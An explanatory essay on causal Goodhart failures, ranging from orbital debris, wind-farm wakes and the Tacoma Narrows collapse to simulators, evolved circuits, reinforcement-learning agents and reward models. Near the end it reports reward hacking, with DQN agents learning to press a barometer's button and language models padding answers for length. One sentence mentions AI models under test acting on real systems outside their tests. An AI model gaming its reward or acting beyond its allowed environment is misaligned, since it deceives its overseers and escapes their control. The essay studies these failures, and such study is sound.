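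These figures are invented, but exploding rockets have left debris that later hit other spacecraft. Kessler (2009), in *The Kessler Syndrome*, recalls the discovery around the end of the 1970s that 19 explosions of American upper stages had produced 42 per cent of all catalogued objects in orbit. In 1996 a fragment from an Ariane rocket that had exploded ten years earlier cut a boom off the satellite Cerise. Those rockets were on ordinary missions, whereas in 2007 a Chinese test of an anti-satellite weapon produced more than 2,000 fragments large enough to catalogue.

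Fragments can also create more fragments. *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), by the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, described how each collision between satellites would raise the chance of further collisions until a belt of debris formed around the Earth. The number of possible collisions depends on the number of pairs of objects, so for N objects in similar orbits

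Collisions per year ≈ k × N²

where k depends on their size, speed and spacing. Doubling the number of objects doubles the number of explosions but quadruples the number of collisions.

The 1978 paper estimated 0.013 catastrophic collisions a year for a catalogue of 3,866 objects. By 2009 the catalogue held about 13,000 objects, and on Kessler's figures the rate had risen tenfold, to 0.13 a year, or one every eight years. Under the same formula, launching an object in 2009 added over three times as much collision risk as launching one in 1978.

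A fairly small fragment can destroy a large satellite. In *The Kessler Syndrome*, Kessler, Johnson and colleagues put the threshold for breakup at 40 joules of impact energy per gram of the satellite. At 10 kilometres per second, a 1-kilogram fragment carries 50 million joules, enough to break up a 1,250-kilogram satellite. Tests suggested that 90 to 100 of the resulting pieces would each be large enough to break up another satellite of that size.

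The 1978 paper predicted that collisions would become an important source of debris around 2000. Three minor accidental collisions between catalogued objects had occurred since 1991, and in February 2009 the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 destroyed each other, leaving more than 1,500 catalogued fragments. One catastrophic collision is too few to confirm a rate, but it is consistent with the prediction. Kessler and colleagues expected even a significant change in small debris to take decades at the densities of the time, contrary to the popular idea of a chain reaction that would quickly close off space.

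The European Space Agency publishes more recent figures. ESA (2026) estimates that in August 2024 the Earth had around it:

- 54,000 objects larger than 10 centimetres, including about 9,300 working satellites
- 1.2 million objects between 1 and 10 centimetres
- 130 million objects between 1 millimetre and 1 centimetre

In 2025, more than 300 launches put over 4,000 satellites and other payloads into orbit. ESA simulated the next 200 years, starting from the population of objects in orbit in January 2025. In the simulation, debris in low orbits increased even with no further launches, because objects already there kept colliding. If launches and disposal continued on current trends, the risk reached four times the level ESA treats as a first target for sustainable use. Spent rocket stages made up 65 per cent of the present risk on ESA's risk index, far more than working satellites.

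The squared relation matters more for the future than for the present because, according to ESA, explosions and other break-ups still produce more fragments than collisions do. The evidence that debris is already a hazard is therefore stronger than the evidence about how fast it will grow, which comes from models.

Harm from satellite collisions is only sometimes causal Goodhart. Suppose a company picks an orbit because satellites there have rarely been hit, then launches a thousand of its own. If its failed satellites hit its working ones, its launches have made the old loss rate a poor guide to its future losses. But if the debris mostly hits other companies' satellites, its estimate of its own losses may stay accurate, and the harm to others is ordinary pollution.

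### Wind farms

A wind farm developer's goal is the energy the farm will produce over its life. The proxy is a forecast of that output, based on wind measured at the site before construction. Once built, the turbines slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant use this as their example of a causal failure.

Small changes in wind speed matter a great deal because the power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed. The energy in each kilogram of moving air is proportional to the speed squared, and the mass of air that passes through the rotor each second is proportional to the speed. Multiplying the two gives

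Power ∝ speed³

If the wind slows by 10 per cent, the available power falls by about 27 per cent (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The average loss in output is smaller because a turbine has a maximum output. If it reaches that maximum at 12 metres per second, a drop in wind speed from 10 to 9 metres per second reduces output by about 27 per cent, but a drop from 15 to 13.5 does not reduce it at all.

Suppose five turbines stand in a line in moderate wind, and each one after the first gets wind 10 per cent slower than the original measurement. Together they produce 1 + 4 × 0.73 = 3.9 times as much as a single turbine in undisturbed wind. A developer who multiplied the single turbine's output by five would expect 28 per cent more energy than the farm delivers. Each added turbine still raised the total, as the first few windmills did in the earlier example.

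Real forecasts allow for this slowing, but they can underestimate it. In October 2019 the Danish energy company Ørsted, which builds and runs offshore wind farms, announced that its forecasts had done so. After analysing production data from its farms, Ørsted (2019) concluded that it had underestimated two effects:

- The wake is the slower wind behind a turbine. It spreads and gradually recovers its speed, but it can reach other turbines first.
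- Blockage is the slowing of the wind as it approaches the turbines. For a whole farm, the effect is larger than the sum of the effects of its individual turbines.

Ørsted lowered the expected lifetime load factor for a group of European wind farms from 48–50 per cent to around 48 per cent. The load factor is the energy a farm produces as a share of what it would produce at constant full power. Measured from the middle of the old range, the cut is about 2 per cent of output. The cut covers only the losses that the old forecasts missed, so the total loss from wakes and blockage is larger.

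Power varies with the cube of wind speed, so an error of less than 1 per cent in wind speed would be enough to cause a 2 per cent error in power, at least in winds too weak for full output. Ørsted also cut its expected return on seven projects from 7.5–8.5 per cent to 7–8 per cent, partly because of wind. Taiwan had also lowered the price it would pay for electricity, and expected costs in the United States had risen, while savings elsewhere made up part of the difference.

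The shortfall had been visible in Ørsted's production figures for years, but the company had attributed it to other causes, such as weaker winds than expected, turbines out of service, deliberate cuts in output and changes to the start-up schedule for new turbines. A causal failure that lowers output by a few per cent is easy to mistake for bad luck, because there are several other possible explanations for a shortfall each year.

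Ørsted thought the rest of the industry had probably made the same error. Outside experts' forecasts had mostly been more optimistic than Ørsted's, and a report by the consultancy DNV GL also found that the industry underestimated blockage. Because Ørsted was announcing bad news, it had a reason to say that its competitors shared the problem, but it had little reason to invent a loss that lowered its own targets.

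Wakes can also reach neighbouring farms. Ørsted used radar to map the wind in three dimensions and was developing a new model of wakes over longer distances. Early results suggested that the wind recovers more slowly than the company had assumed. Ørsted also raised its estimate of how many other farms would be built nearby.

Whether a neighbour's wake counts as causal Goodhart depends on who the regulator is. If another company builds upwind, the first developer's forecast fails because of someone else's action, which is "generalization" rather than "tampering" under Fronsdal's split. But if a government leases ten areas of sea based on wind measurements taken before any of them had turbines, the government is the regulator, and its own leasing makes the measurements out of date.

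Manheim and Garrabrant also use wind to illustrate extremal failure, with two examples that don't require anyone to change the wind. An instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure, so the usual relation between measured wind and damage fails in a severe storm. The relation between wind speed and height also changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

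The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, months after it opened. Its designers wanted it to withstand the wind, and they relied on a static check, calculating whether it could bear the steady sideways push of a strong wind. The bridge passed, though its deck was unusually thin and narrow.

An earlier plan called for a stiff frame of crossed steel beams almost 8 metres deep under the road. As EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* recounts, the final design replaced it with solid girders only about 2.5 metres deep, which made the bridge cheaper, lighter and more flexible. WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, from the state's transport department, describes the design as the culmination of a trend towards longer, narrower bridges with less stiffening. The table shows how far it went beyond earlier bridges, and what engineers built in its place:

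| Bridge | Girder depth to length of main span | Width to length of main span |
|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 1:120 | 1:33 |
| Golden Gate | 1:168 | 1:47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1:209 | 1:31 |
| Tacoma Narrows (1940) | 1:350 | 1:72 |
| Tacoma Narrows (replacement) | 1:112 | 1:46 |

On the morning of 7 November 1940, the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved up and down in a wind of about 42 miles an hour (68 kilometres an hour). Shortly after ten o'clock, it suddenly began to twist. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) gives the rate as 12 twists a minute, timed with a stopwatch by Frederick Farquharson, an engineer who was on the bridge that day. After about an hour, a 600-foot section of road fell into the water, and most of the remaining main span followed six minutes later.

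Newspapers and later physics textbooks blamed resonance, which is what happens when someone pushes a swing in time with its motion. Wind passing a deck does shed swirls of air, called vortices, at a regular rate, and they could in principle push in time with the bridge. The usual formula for their rate is

Vortices per second = 0.11 × wind speed / depth of the deck

With a wind of 61.6 feet per second and a depth of 8 feet, this gives a vortex frequency of about 0.85 per second, which STRUCTURE magazine rounds to 1. The deck twisted only 0.2 times a second, so the vortices could not have been pushing in time with it. Resonance should also peak at a particular wind speed, but the effect that destroyed the bridge grows steadily with wind speed.

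Engineers now attribute the collapse to torsional flutter. As the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around it, and the resulting forces pushed it further in the direction it was already moving. The wind could be steady, because the deck's motion set the timing of these forces.

A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare captures this in one equation. If θ is the angle of twist, θ′ the speed at which it changes and θ″ the rate at which that speed changes, then

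θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here ω sets how fast the deck naturally twists, b is the friction that removes energy from the motion, and a is the effect of the wind, which adds energy. The twisting dies away when a is smaller than b, and when a is larger it grows in proportion to e^((a − b)t/2), where t is time.

Suppose that b = 0.02 per second and that a is 0.0005 times the wind speed in miles per hour. (These numbers are invented.) The critical speed is then 40 miles an hour:

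- At 30 miles an hour, the twisting halves every 4.6 minutes.
- At 42 miles an hour, it doubles every 23 minutes.
- At 60 miles an hour, it doubles every 2.3 minutes.

The static check missed the danger because it applies to a deck that isn't moving. In that case θ′ is zero, so the term containing a and b vanishes whatever their values. A deck strong enough to bear a steady push may still twist in a way that doesn't die away.

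Researchers agree that the air fed energy into the bridge's twisting, but some details of how it did so remained unsettled for decades. In 1991 the engineers Billah and Scanlan showed that the bridge's own motion had driven the twisting. *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* notes a later objection that they had not directly linked the vortices to the growth of the motion. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* (2004) offered a physical model of the feedback and argued that there had always been plenty of evidence for it.

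The argument for calling this causal Goodhart is that it resembles the wind farm. In both cases, engineers started from the wind as it was before they built anything, and the finished structure changed the airflow. A force calculated for a motionless deck was no longer accurate once the real deck began to twist.

The case for calling it extremal is that no bridge in the table had such a thin deck for its length. As with Challenger, though, the proxy itself was not extreme, because the bridge's resistance to steady wind was not unusually high.

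Garrabrant's test counts against calling the collapse causal. If someone had picked an equally thin existing bridge from a list because it passed the static check, that bridge would have fluttered in the same wind. Picking it would not have changed anything, so the collapse looks more like the result of an omission in the check that an extreme design exposed. Small models could have revealed the omission, since Farquharson had seen the same twisting in his early ones, according to the American Physical Society (APS).

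The case can also be read as partly causal. In earlier bridges, deep, heavy decks may have provided resistance to both steady wind and twisting. If so, the static check was a reasonable proxy for resistance to twisting while engineers built such decks. The Tacoma designers then found a cheaper way to pass the check, and their bridge resisted steady wind but not twisting. That would be causal Goodhart, but three earlier bridges are too few to show that the check had ever been a good guide to twisting.

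### What separates the clear cases from the doubtful ones

| Case | Goal | Proxy | What people changed | Size of the change | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in orbit | Reliable rocket | Share of test rockets that survive | Number of fragments in orbit | Survival falls from 98% to 95% (invented) | Causal |
| Wind farm | Energy over its life | Forecast from earlier wind | Wind speed at the turbines | About 2% less output than Ørsted had forecast | Causal |
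| Challenger | Safe return of the crew | Record of 24 safe flights | Launch conditions | About 8 °C below the previous coldest launch | Omission |
| Tacoma Narrows | Bridge that stands in wind | Strength against a steady push | Depth of the deck | From almost 8 metres to about 2.5 | Mostly omission |

In the causal cases, the proxy was accurate before the action, or would have been with good measurements, and the action changed something an instrument could detect. A wind gauge behind a new turbine shows slower air than it did before construction. Radar shows more fragments after a rocket explodes than before. Repeating the original measurement therefore reveals the failure, if someone attributes the difference to the right cause.

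The Challenger engineers needed a different measurement, of how well the joint sealed near freezing. Repeating the original measurement would not have helped, because a strip of the same rubber would have stiffened at the same temperature the day before the launch and the day after.

The bridge is harder to classify because the answer depends on which quantity the engineers remeasure. The wind approaching from a distance would be the same with or without the bridge, and the force on a deck held still would match the original calculation. Only the force on a moving deck would differ, and the static check had never included that force.

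## Why a simulation can miss the failure

A rocket team can simulate thousands of designs without launching anything, but its flight computer gets only one flight. In his 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*, the AI researcher Abram Demski calls the first kind of optimisation "selection" and the second "control".

### Selection and control

In selection, a process tries an option, finds out how good it is and then tries another. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search method that a computer might use to set the weights of a neural network. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters.

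His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path, and every turn affects where it can go next. Its sensors give it some information along the way, but nobody learns the full result until it hits or misses.

Demski gives examples instead of a formal definition, and he says at the end that he is still somewhat confused. One of his borderline cases is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. The odds never change, as in selection, but Demski counts the problem as control because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull. For causal Goodhart, the fixed odds matter more than the money. If playing a machine doesn't change its odds, its past payouts remain as good a guide as before, however much the gambler has lost.

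Selection often happens within control. A chess program can't take back a move, but it picks each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski compares the search to a map and the real game to the territory. The search can only be as good as the program's model, but the result depends on what happens in the real game.

Suppose a company wants a program to run the heating in office buildings. The company's goal is for the buildings to be pleasant to work in and cheap to heat. Its proxy is the energy saved while the thermometer reads 20 °C. In existing buildings, this proxy tracks the goal well because most of those that need little energy to stay at 20 °C have good insulation.

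The company simulates 1,000 candidate programs. Half of them save 10 per cent of the energy by timing the heating better. The other half save 20 per cent by keeping the air vents shut, which makes a real building damp. The simulator doesn't model damp, so a program that shuts the vents scores highest.

The simulations can't cause causal Goodhart, because they close no real vents and a low heating bill still indicates good insulation. The failure begins when the company installs the highest-scoring program. From then on, a low bill may indicate shut vents instead. The search made this outcome more likely, because the highest-scoring program always shuts the vents, whereas a program picked at random would have done so half the time.

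Demski reached a similar view in a later exchange with Manheim. He suggested that causal failure applies to selection only when the selection serves a controller, in which case it is an error in the controller's model of the world. He had also suggested that the other kinds of Goodhart failure might not apply to controllers, because a controller often has no explicit proxy to compare with the goal. He endorsed all of this only weakly, and soon withdrew the claim that the categories don't apply to controllers, saying they were just more complex to apply.

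His suggestion about causal failure fits the heating company if "controller" covers anyone who acts on the result of a search. It fits less well when the search itself does the damage, as when debris from one test rocket destroys the next. The suggestion still holds if we say that such tests are not pure selection, since one trial affects another. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models under test had acted on real computer systems outside the tests, so those tests also changed the world.

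### Manheim's argument about deployment

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that we should expect causal mistakes to appear when AI systems are fully deployed, and not in the limited tests beforehand. The argument has two premises:

- People usually choose which actions a deployed system can take, and they use their own causal knowledge to do so. A heating program that can only switch the boiler on and off can't shut the vents.
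- Test worlds are usually very well specified. Working out causes becomes difficult only in systems with complex dynamics that nobody fully understands.

Limiting a system's methods can protect against this failure, and so can fully understanding the world it acts in. A system that can pursue its goal by any method, in a world nobody fully understands, has neither protection, so the failure should appear at deployment.

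Manheim called his conclusions provisional and mentioned a possible counterexample, which he had heard secondhand. While developing World of Bits, a system in which programs learn to use websites, OpenAI reportedly gave a learning program a web browser and control of the mouse, which caused strange problems and may have crashed the entire system. If the story is true, the failure did appear in a test, but the example supports his reasoning more than it undermines it, because nobody had restricted the program to a short list of safe actions.

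The first premise described AI in 2018 better than it does now, because companies have since released agents that can operate a whole computer. The second premise has a gap. A test world can be fully specified in its code and still be unfamiliar to a program that has to learn how it works. Take a toy farm with two equations:

Harvest = 100 − 3 × birds − insects

Insects = 60 − 5 × birds

With 10 birds there are 10 insects, and the harvest is 60. A program that has only seen the farm in this state might treat the insects as constant, remove all the birds and expect a harvest of 90. But the insects would rise to 60, and the harvest would fall to 40. The designers would see the whole mistake during testing.

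So designers can build causal Goodhart into a simulation if they know the path. El-Mhamdi and Hoang did this by giving a simulated user preferences that drifted towards past recommendations. But if the farm's designers leave out the second equation and fix the insects at 10, the test gives a harvest of 90. Manheim's conclusion therefore holds only for paths that nobody put into the test. This claim is narrower than his but still worrying, because people are least likely to have prepared for those paths.

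Manheim made an exception for "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. An oracle's recommendation to remove the birds doesn't itself harm the harvest, but people usually consult an oracle because they plan to act. If the farmer follows the advice, the harvest is still 40. Manheim later said that oracles are not a clear solution, because relying on a powerful one can lead to irreversible changes.

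### Where the simulator and the world part ways

The heating program shows how a causal failure can pass through testing unnoticed.

The simulator may leave out the path, as this one leaves out damp. Designers include what they think is relevant, and every addition takes time to program and run. In a real building, a vent affects moisture, noise and smells as well as heat. Someone should check the missing effects if a control has only one effect in the simulator but several in reality, and the winning program uses it much more than a human operator would.

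A simulator can also include a quantity but hold it fixed when in reality it would respond to the design. Designers often replay recorded data, which is a warning sign if the design could influence what was recorded. A simulation of office heating can safely replay last year's weather, which the heating doesn't change, but not the times when people opened the windows, because people open windows when they feel hot. A program that overheats the building early in the morning would look efficient in the simulator, while in reality the staff would let the heat out. Wind measurements taken before anyone builds the turbines have the same weakness, because the turbines change the wind.

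Effects that are too small to notice when the company tests one unit can become large when it deploys many. Suppose the program heats a building at 3 a.m., when electricity is cheap, and draws 50 kilowatts. One building makes no difference to the price. Ten thousand buildings would draw 500 megawatts, about the output of a fair-sized power station, and the 3 a.m. price might rise. This can happen whenever a design relies on something it shares with other users, such as a price, a road or a communications network.

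Some harm comes after the simulated period. Mould may take months to spread, so a simulator that includes moisture will still miss it if each run covers only a week. If a quantity is still rising or falling when the run ends, that is a reason to extend the run. For example, if the walls get slightly wetter every simulated day, a week is too short to show how wet they will eventually get.

The measuring instrument may be out of reach in the test only. In the simulator, the thermometer reading is the room temperature by definition. In a real building, a vent may blow warm air at the thermometer:

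Reading = room temperature + warming from the vent

A program that keeps learning after installation could learn to raise the reading easily with this vent and leave the staff cold. It couldn't have learned this in the simulator, where the second term doesn't exist. Designers can look for the problem in the code by checking whether the score comes from the true state of the simulated world or from a sensor that the program could affect. After installation, a second thermometer elsewhere in the room would reveal the problem.

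### Simulators fitted to past records

Some simulators contain no physical equations and simply reproduce the patterns in past data. Suppose the company fits one to last winter's heating logs, and that the real buildings follow this rule, with heating measured by the number of degrees it adds:

Indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + heating

The old thermostats kept every building at exactly 20 °C. When it was 10 °C outside they added 10 degrees, and when it was 0 °C they added 20. In the logs, the indoor temperature is 20 °C however much heating the building received. The simulator therefore predicts that heating has no effect. The winning program switches the heating off, and the indoor temperature falls to 0 °C on the next freezing day.

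Recording the outdoor temperature doesn't solve the problem. In the logs, outdoor temperature and heating always add up to 20, so no amount of this data can separate their effects, but data from a single winter's day with a broken boiler would.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. It follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting questions about a system into three layers: what we see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. The causal hierarchy theorem in the paper implies that, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in higher layers unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

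For every causal model, another model produces the same observational data but responds differently to some intervention.

Their example with two variables concerns a treatment and recovery. In each of two possible worlds, there are four equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | World A: treated? | World A: recovers? | World A: recovers if treated? | World B: treated? | World B: recovers? | World B: recovers if treated? |
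|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The medical records are the same in both worlds. Half the patients are treated, and half of both the treated and the untreated patients recover, so treatment and recovery look unrelated.

If doctors treat everyone, half the patients recover in World A and three-quarters in World B. The treatment does nothing in World A. In World B, the second kind of patient would recover with treatment but never gets it, so the records don't show the benefit. A simulator that matches the records perfectly could therefore describe either world.

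In another of their examples, the records make a harmful drug look helpful. Among patients who take it, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Someone relying on a simulator fitted to these records would give the drug to everyone. But 25 per cent of patients survive if everyone takes it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody does.

The drug helps only the quarter of patients who are naturally resistant to the disease. All of these patients survive with the drug, and 70 per cent survive without it. Among the other patients, none survive with the drug and 30 per cent survive without it. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure and nobody else does. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, so taking it is a sign of resistance. Under the doctors' choices, 44 per cent of patients survive, which is more than if everyone or no one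 were treated. But if everyone is treated, taking the drug no longer indicates resistance.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) applies the same reasoning to digital twins, which are simulators that stand in for a real system. If some of the recorded cases followed a different course of action from the one we want to predict, we can't certify the twin's prediction without further assumptions, even with infinitely many records. This result is standard in causal inference but appears to be less well known among people who write about digital twins.

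Records can still be used to show that a simulator is wrong. In both worlds of the table, a quarter of all patients were treated and recovered, and half were untreated. If everyone had been treated, that quarter would still have recovered, along with anywhere from none to all of the untreated half. The recovery rate would therefore have been between 25 and 75 per cent, and any simulator that predicts a rate outside this range must be wrong. The rates in worlds A and B are both within it.

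Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible. It means that people have to add knowledge the data don't contain. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe the study of interventions as needing assumptions beyond those for studying associations. In the drug example, it would be enough to know that blood pressure was the only thing about a patient that influenced the doctors' choice. We could then compare patients with the same symptom:

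| | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

The averages match the true effects of treating everyone and treating no one. But if the doctors had also noticed something that nobody wrote down, the same calculation could be wrong, and we might not be able to tell from the records.

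The theorem matters less for simulators built from known mechanisms. As Bareinboim and colleagues note, someone who knows the mechanisms, as is sometimes possible in Newtonian physics or molecular biology, can simulate an intervention directly. The theorem also gives no estimate of how large the error is when someone relies on records alone. Many practical simulators combine known mechanisms with patterns taken from records. A heating simulator might take heat flow through a wall from physics and staff behaviour from last year's logs, and the staff behaviour deserves more suspicion. It helps to check whether the records include times when someone changed a setting for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If they don't, matching the records doesn't test whether the simulator can predict the effect of an intervention.

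### Circuits that used their surroundings

Experiments in electronics show how many physical paths a sensible simulator can leave out. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a computer search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The search used a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The circuit could have 100 of these cells but no clock, even though each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

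A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The search started with 50 random strings, tested each one on the real chip for five seconds, and produced the next generation by copying, mixing and mutating the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells as possible constant to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of these had no connecting path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit. He suggested that the influence travelled through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A simulator that treated the cells as logic gates joined by wires would have shown no effect.

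The circuit also depended on its position on the chip and on the temperature. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there. The original circuit worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures that had occurred during the search. At 23.5 °C and 43 °C, both outside that range, its output was no longer steady for one of the two tones.

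*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search using ten transistors. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, at 25 kilohertz. Half of the 20 runs produced one within 1 per cent of that frequency. He then simulated the circuits, including all the stray capacitance he expected in the hardware, but the simulated versions did not oscillate. Replacing the real transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

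Some circuits scored well without oscillating reliably. They had apparently picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to score well. Layzell had made this easier by rewarding any strong output, even noise, because his first attempts without that reward had failed to produce oscillation.

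In an earlier experiment, Layzell's circuits worked while he had an oscilloscope attached and stopped when he unplugged it, because they used the oscilloscope as a path to zero volts. When he simulated a circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked. So a simulator can reproduce an unusual path like this once somebody has identified it.

Bird and Layzell conclude that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a new kind of sensor. The programmer has to decide in advance how the surroundings can affect the device, and including every possible influence would take too much computation. The argument is convincing for sensors nobody has thought of, but it doesn't show that simulations of ordinary designs are usually wrong.

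Most of these results are not causal Goodhart, because the searches only chose among circuits, and choosing the accidental radio didn't change how it worked. The oscilloscope case comes closest. Attaching the oscilloscope to check the circuit also made the circuit work, so the trace on the screen didn't show what the circuit would do on its own.

### What better tests can catch

A richer simulation can deal with most of the heating company's problems once someone has identified them. The designers can add moisture, let the simulated staff open windows when they feel hot, run 10,000 buildings together, extend each run to a year and put the simulated thermometer next to a vent. But the people deciding what to add are often the ones who left these things out. Adding detail to what the simulation already covers doesn't help much, because a finer model of air temperature still leaves out moisture.

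Randomising the parameters means changing the simulator's uncertain numbers from run to run, so a design has to work for many values. This catches designs that depend on one number being exactly right, but it can't add a link that the simulator lacks. On the toy farm, suppose the designers are unsure how much each bird eats and vary the figure from 1 to 5, while the insects stay at 10. In every run, removing all ten birds appears to raise the harvest, by between 10 and 50. But the simulator omits the birds' control of insects, and losing that reduces the harvest by 50, so the true change is between −40 and 0.

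Varying the number of insects at random doesn't help either, because the simulation still has no equation connecting the number of insects to the number of birds.

Testing on varied real hardware can catch more failures than a simulation. Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on all of them. The chips would differ in ways that nobody had listed, so a circuit couldn't rely on the peculiarities of one. He expected this to help but didn't promise it would work. It wouldn't expose a circuit that relied on something all the chips shared, such as a radio signal in the laboratory.

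Staged deployment means installing the design in a few places before using it everywhere. If the company starts with ten buildings, the damp can appear even though nobody thought to simulate it. The company will catch it only if someone looks at the walls and the stage lasts long enough for the damp to develop.

Effects that depend on scale are harder to detect. If 10,000 buildings would raise the night-time price of electricity by 10 per cent, and the rise is proportional to the number of buildings, ten buildings would raise it by 0.01 per cent. Even at full scale, comparing buildings with and without the program could miss the effect, because both pay the higher price. The company would have to compare whole regions with separate electricity prices.

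Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Shutting the vents may be harmless in a draughty building, and sealing the windows may be harmless while the vents are open, but doing both may cause damp. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that even randomised trials can't establish causal structure well unless they cover every combination. Twenty on/off settings have 1,048,576 combinations, but this is the worst case. If harm arises only from two settings acting together, there are 190 pairs to check.

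## AI systems that act on learned correlations

In 2017, Garrabrant gave two reasons for not having a good AI example of causal Goodhart. Most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem, and he thought those that did could easily avoid it. The first reason no longer holds, because companies now train language models on scores that stand in for quality, and doctors can use a model's predictions to decide whom to treat. It is less clear how easily such systems avoid the error.

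### The dog and the barometer

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Hal Ashton of University College London tested this with a dog in Scotland that wants a walk. The dog earns 8 points for walking without a coat in the sun and 4 for walking with a coat in the rain. It loses 8 points for choosing the wrong clothes and 1 point for each period it waits indoors.

In each period, air pressure is equally likely to be high or low. High pressure brings sun in the next period with probability 0.9, and low pressure brings rain with the same probability. The dog can't see the pressure, but it has a barometer that is right 90 per cent of the time. The barometer has a button that sets its next reading to high.

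The causal graph is the same as for the captain's barometer, and pressing the button cuts the same arrow as turning the needle.

If the reading is high and the dog hasn't pressed the button, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the dog averages 5.12 points by walking without a coat. If the dog has pressed the button, the chance of sun is 0.5 and the same walk averages 0 points. The best plan is to wait for a high reading without pressing the button, which averages 4.12 points. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low, and then leaves without a coat, scores 2.06 on average.

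Ashton trained two standard algorithms on the problem, ten times each. DQN estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. It learns from stored past experiences, including those from behaviour it has since abandoned. A2C learns only from the behaviour it is currently following. The pressure was visible in some runs and hidden in others. Ashton also tried a version in which the pressure had a 75 per cent chance of staying the same from one period to the next.

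| Pressure | DQN: average reward | DQN: runs that learned to press | A2C: average reward | A2C: runs that learned to press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, changes at random | 5.39 | 0 of 10 | 4.80 | 0 of 10 |
| Hidden, changes at random | 2.05 | 10 of 10 | 4.15 | 0 of 10 |
| Visible, tends to persist | 4.60 | 0 of 10 | 4.58 | 0 of 10 |
| Hidden, tends to persist | 0.87 | 10 of 10 | 3.58 | 0 of 10 |

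The error does more harm when pressure persists, because a genuine low reading is then also evidence about later weather. A dog that presses after a low reading and leaves its coat at home finds sun on only 34 per cent of its walks.

Ashton's tentative explanation is that DQN's memory did not record whether the dog had just pressed the button, so genuine and forced high readings looked the same. If a quarter of the high readings in memory came from the button, leaving without a coat at a high reading seems to earn 0.75 × 5.12 = 3.84 points. After the penalty for waiting and a small discount for delay, pressing the button seems to be worth about 2.6 points, although its true value is −1. That estimate is higher than the 1.84 points the dog would earn by putting on its coat at a low reading.

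A2C's success surprised Ashton, who wanted further tests to see whether it would succeed elsewhere. He also conceded that adding past actions to what the dog observes might solve the problem. In real applications, though, the effects of an action may outlast any history the designers think to include.

The experiment is dated. Its networks had two layers of 64 units, and its algorithms date from papers published in 2015 and 2016. It still counts against Garrabrant's view that the error is easy to avoid, since one popular method produced it in all 20 runs with hidden pressure. Ashton knew of no AI research that had explicitly identified causal Goodhart in a failure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues applied the term to reward models, and researchers have since measured what those models respond to.

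### How a reward model learns to pay for length

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. They then train a network to give the preferred answer the higher score, usually with the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When a reward model scores answer A 1 point higher than answer B, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that people prefer A. Once the reward model predicts these choices well, developers train a language model to write answers that score highly.

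This procedure doesn't distinguish what people like from what tends to come with it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw the problem as a causal graph in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Some features of an answer, such as a correct solution, determine its quality. Others, such as length, do not, but length can still affect the score after ordinary training.

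An invented example shows how that arrow gets there. Let I be how informative an answer is, and suppose that this is all its quality consists of. Informative answers tend to be longer, and the reward model can judge their content only roughly:

Length = I + e₁

Apparent content = I + e₂

If I and both random terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate of quality is

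Score = (length + apparent content) / 3

The reward model gives length as much weight as content. This weighting is accurate for answers by writers who have never seen the score, and those of their answers that score 1 have an average quality of exactly 1. But if training makes a language model add 3 units of padding to every answer, the score rises by 1 and the quality does not change.

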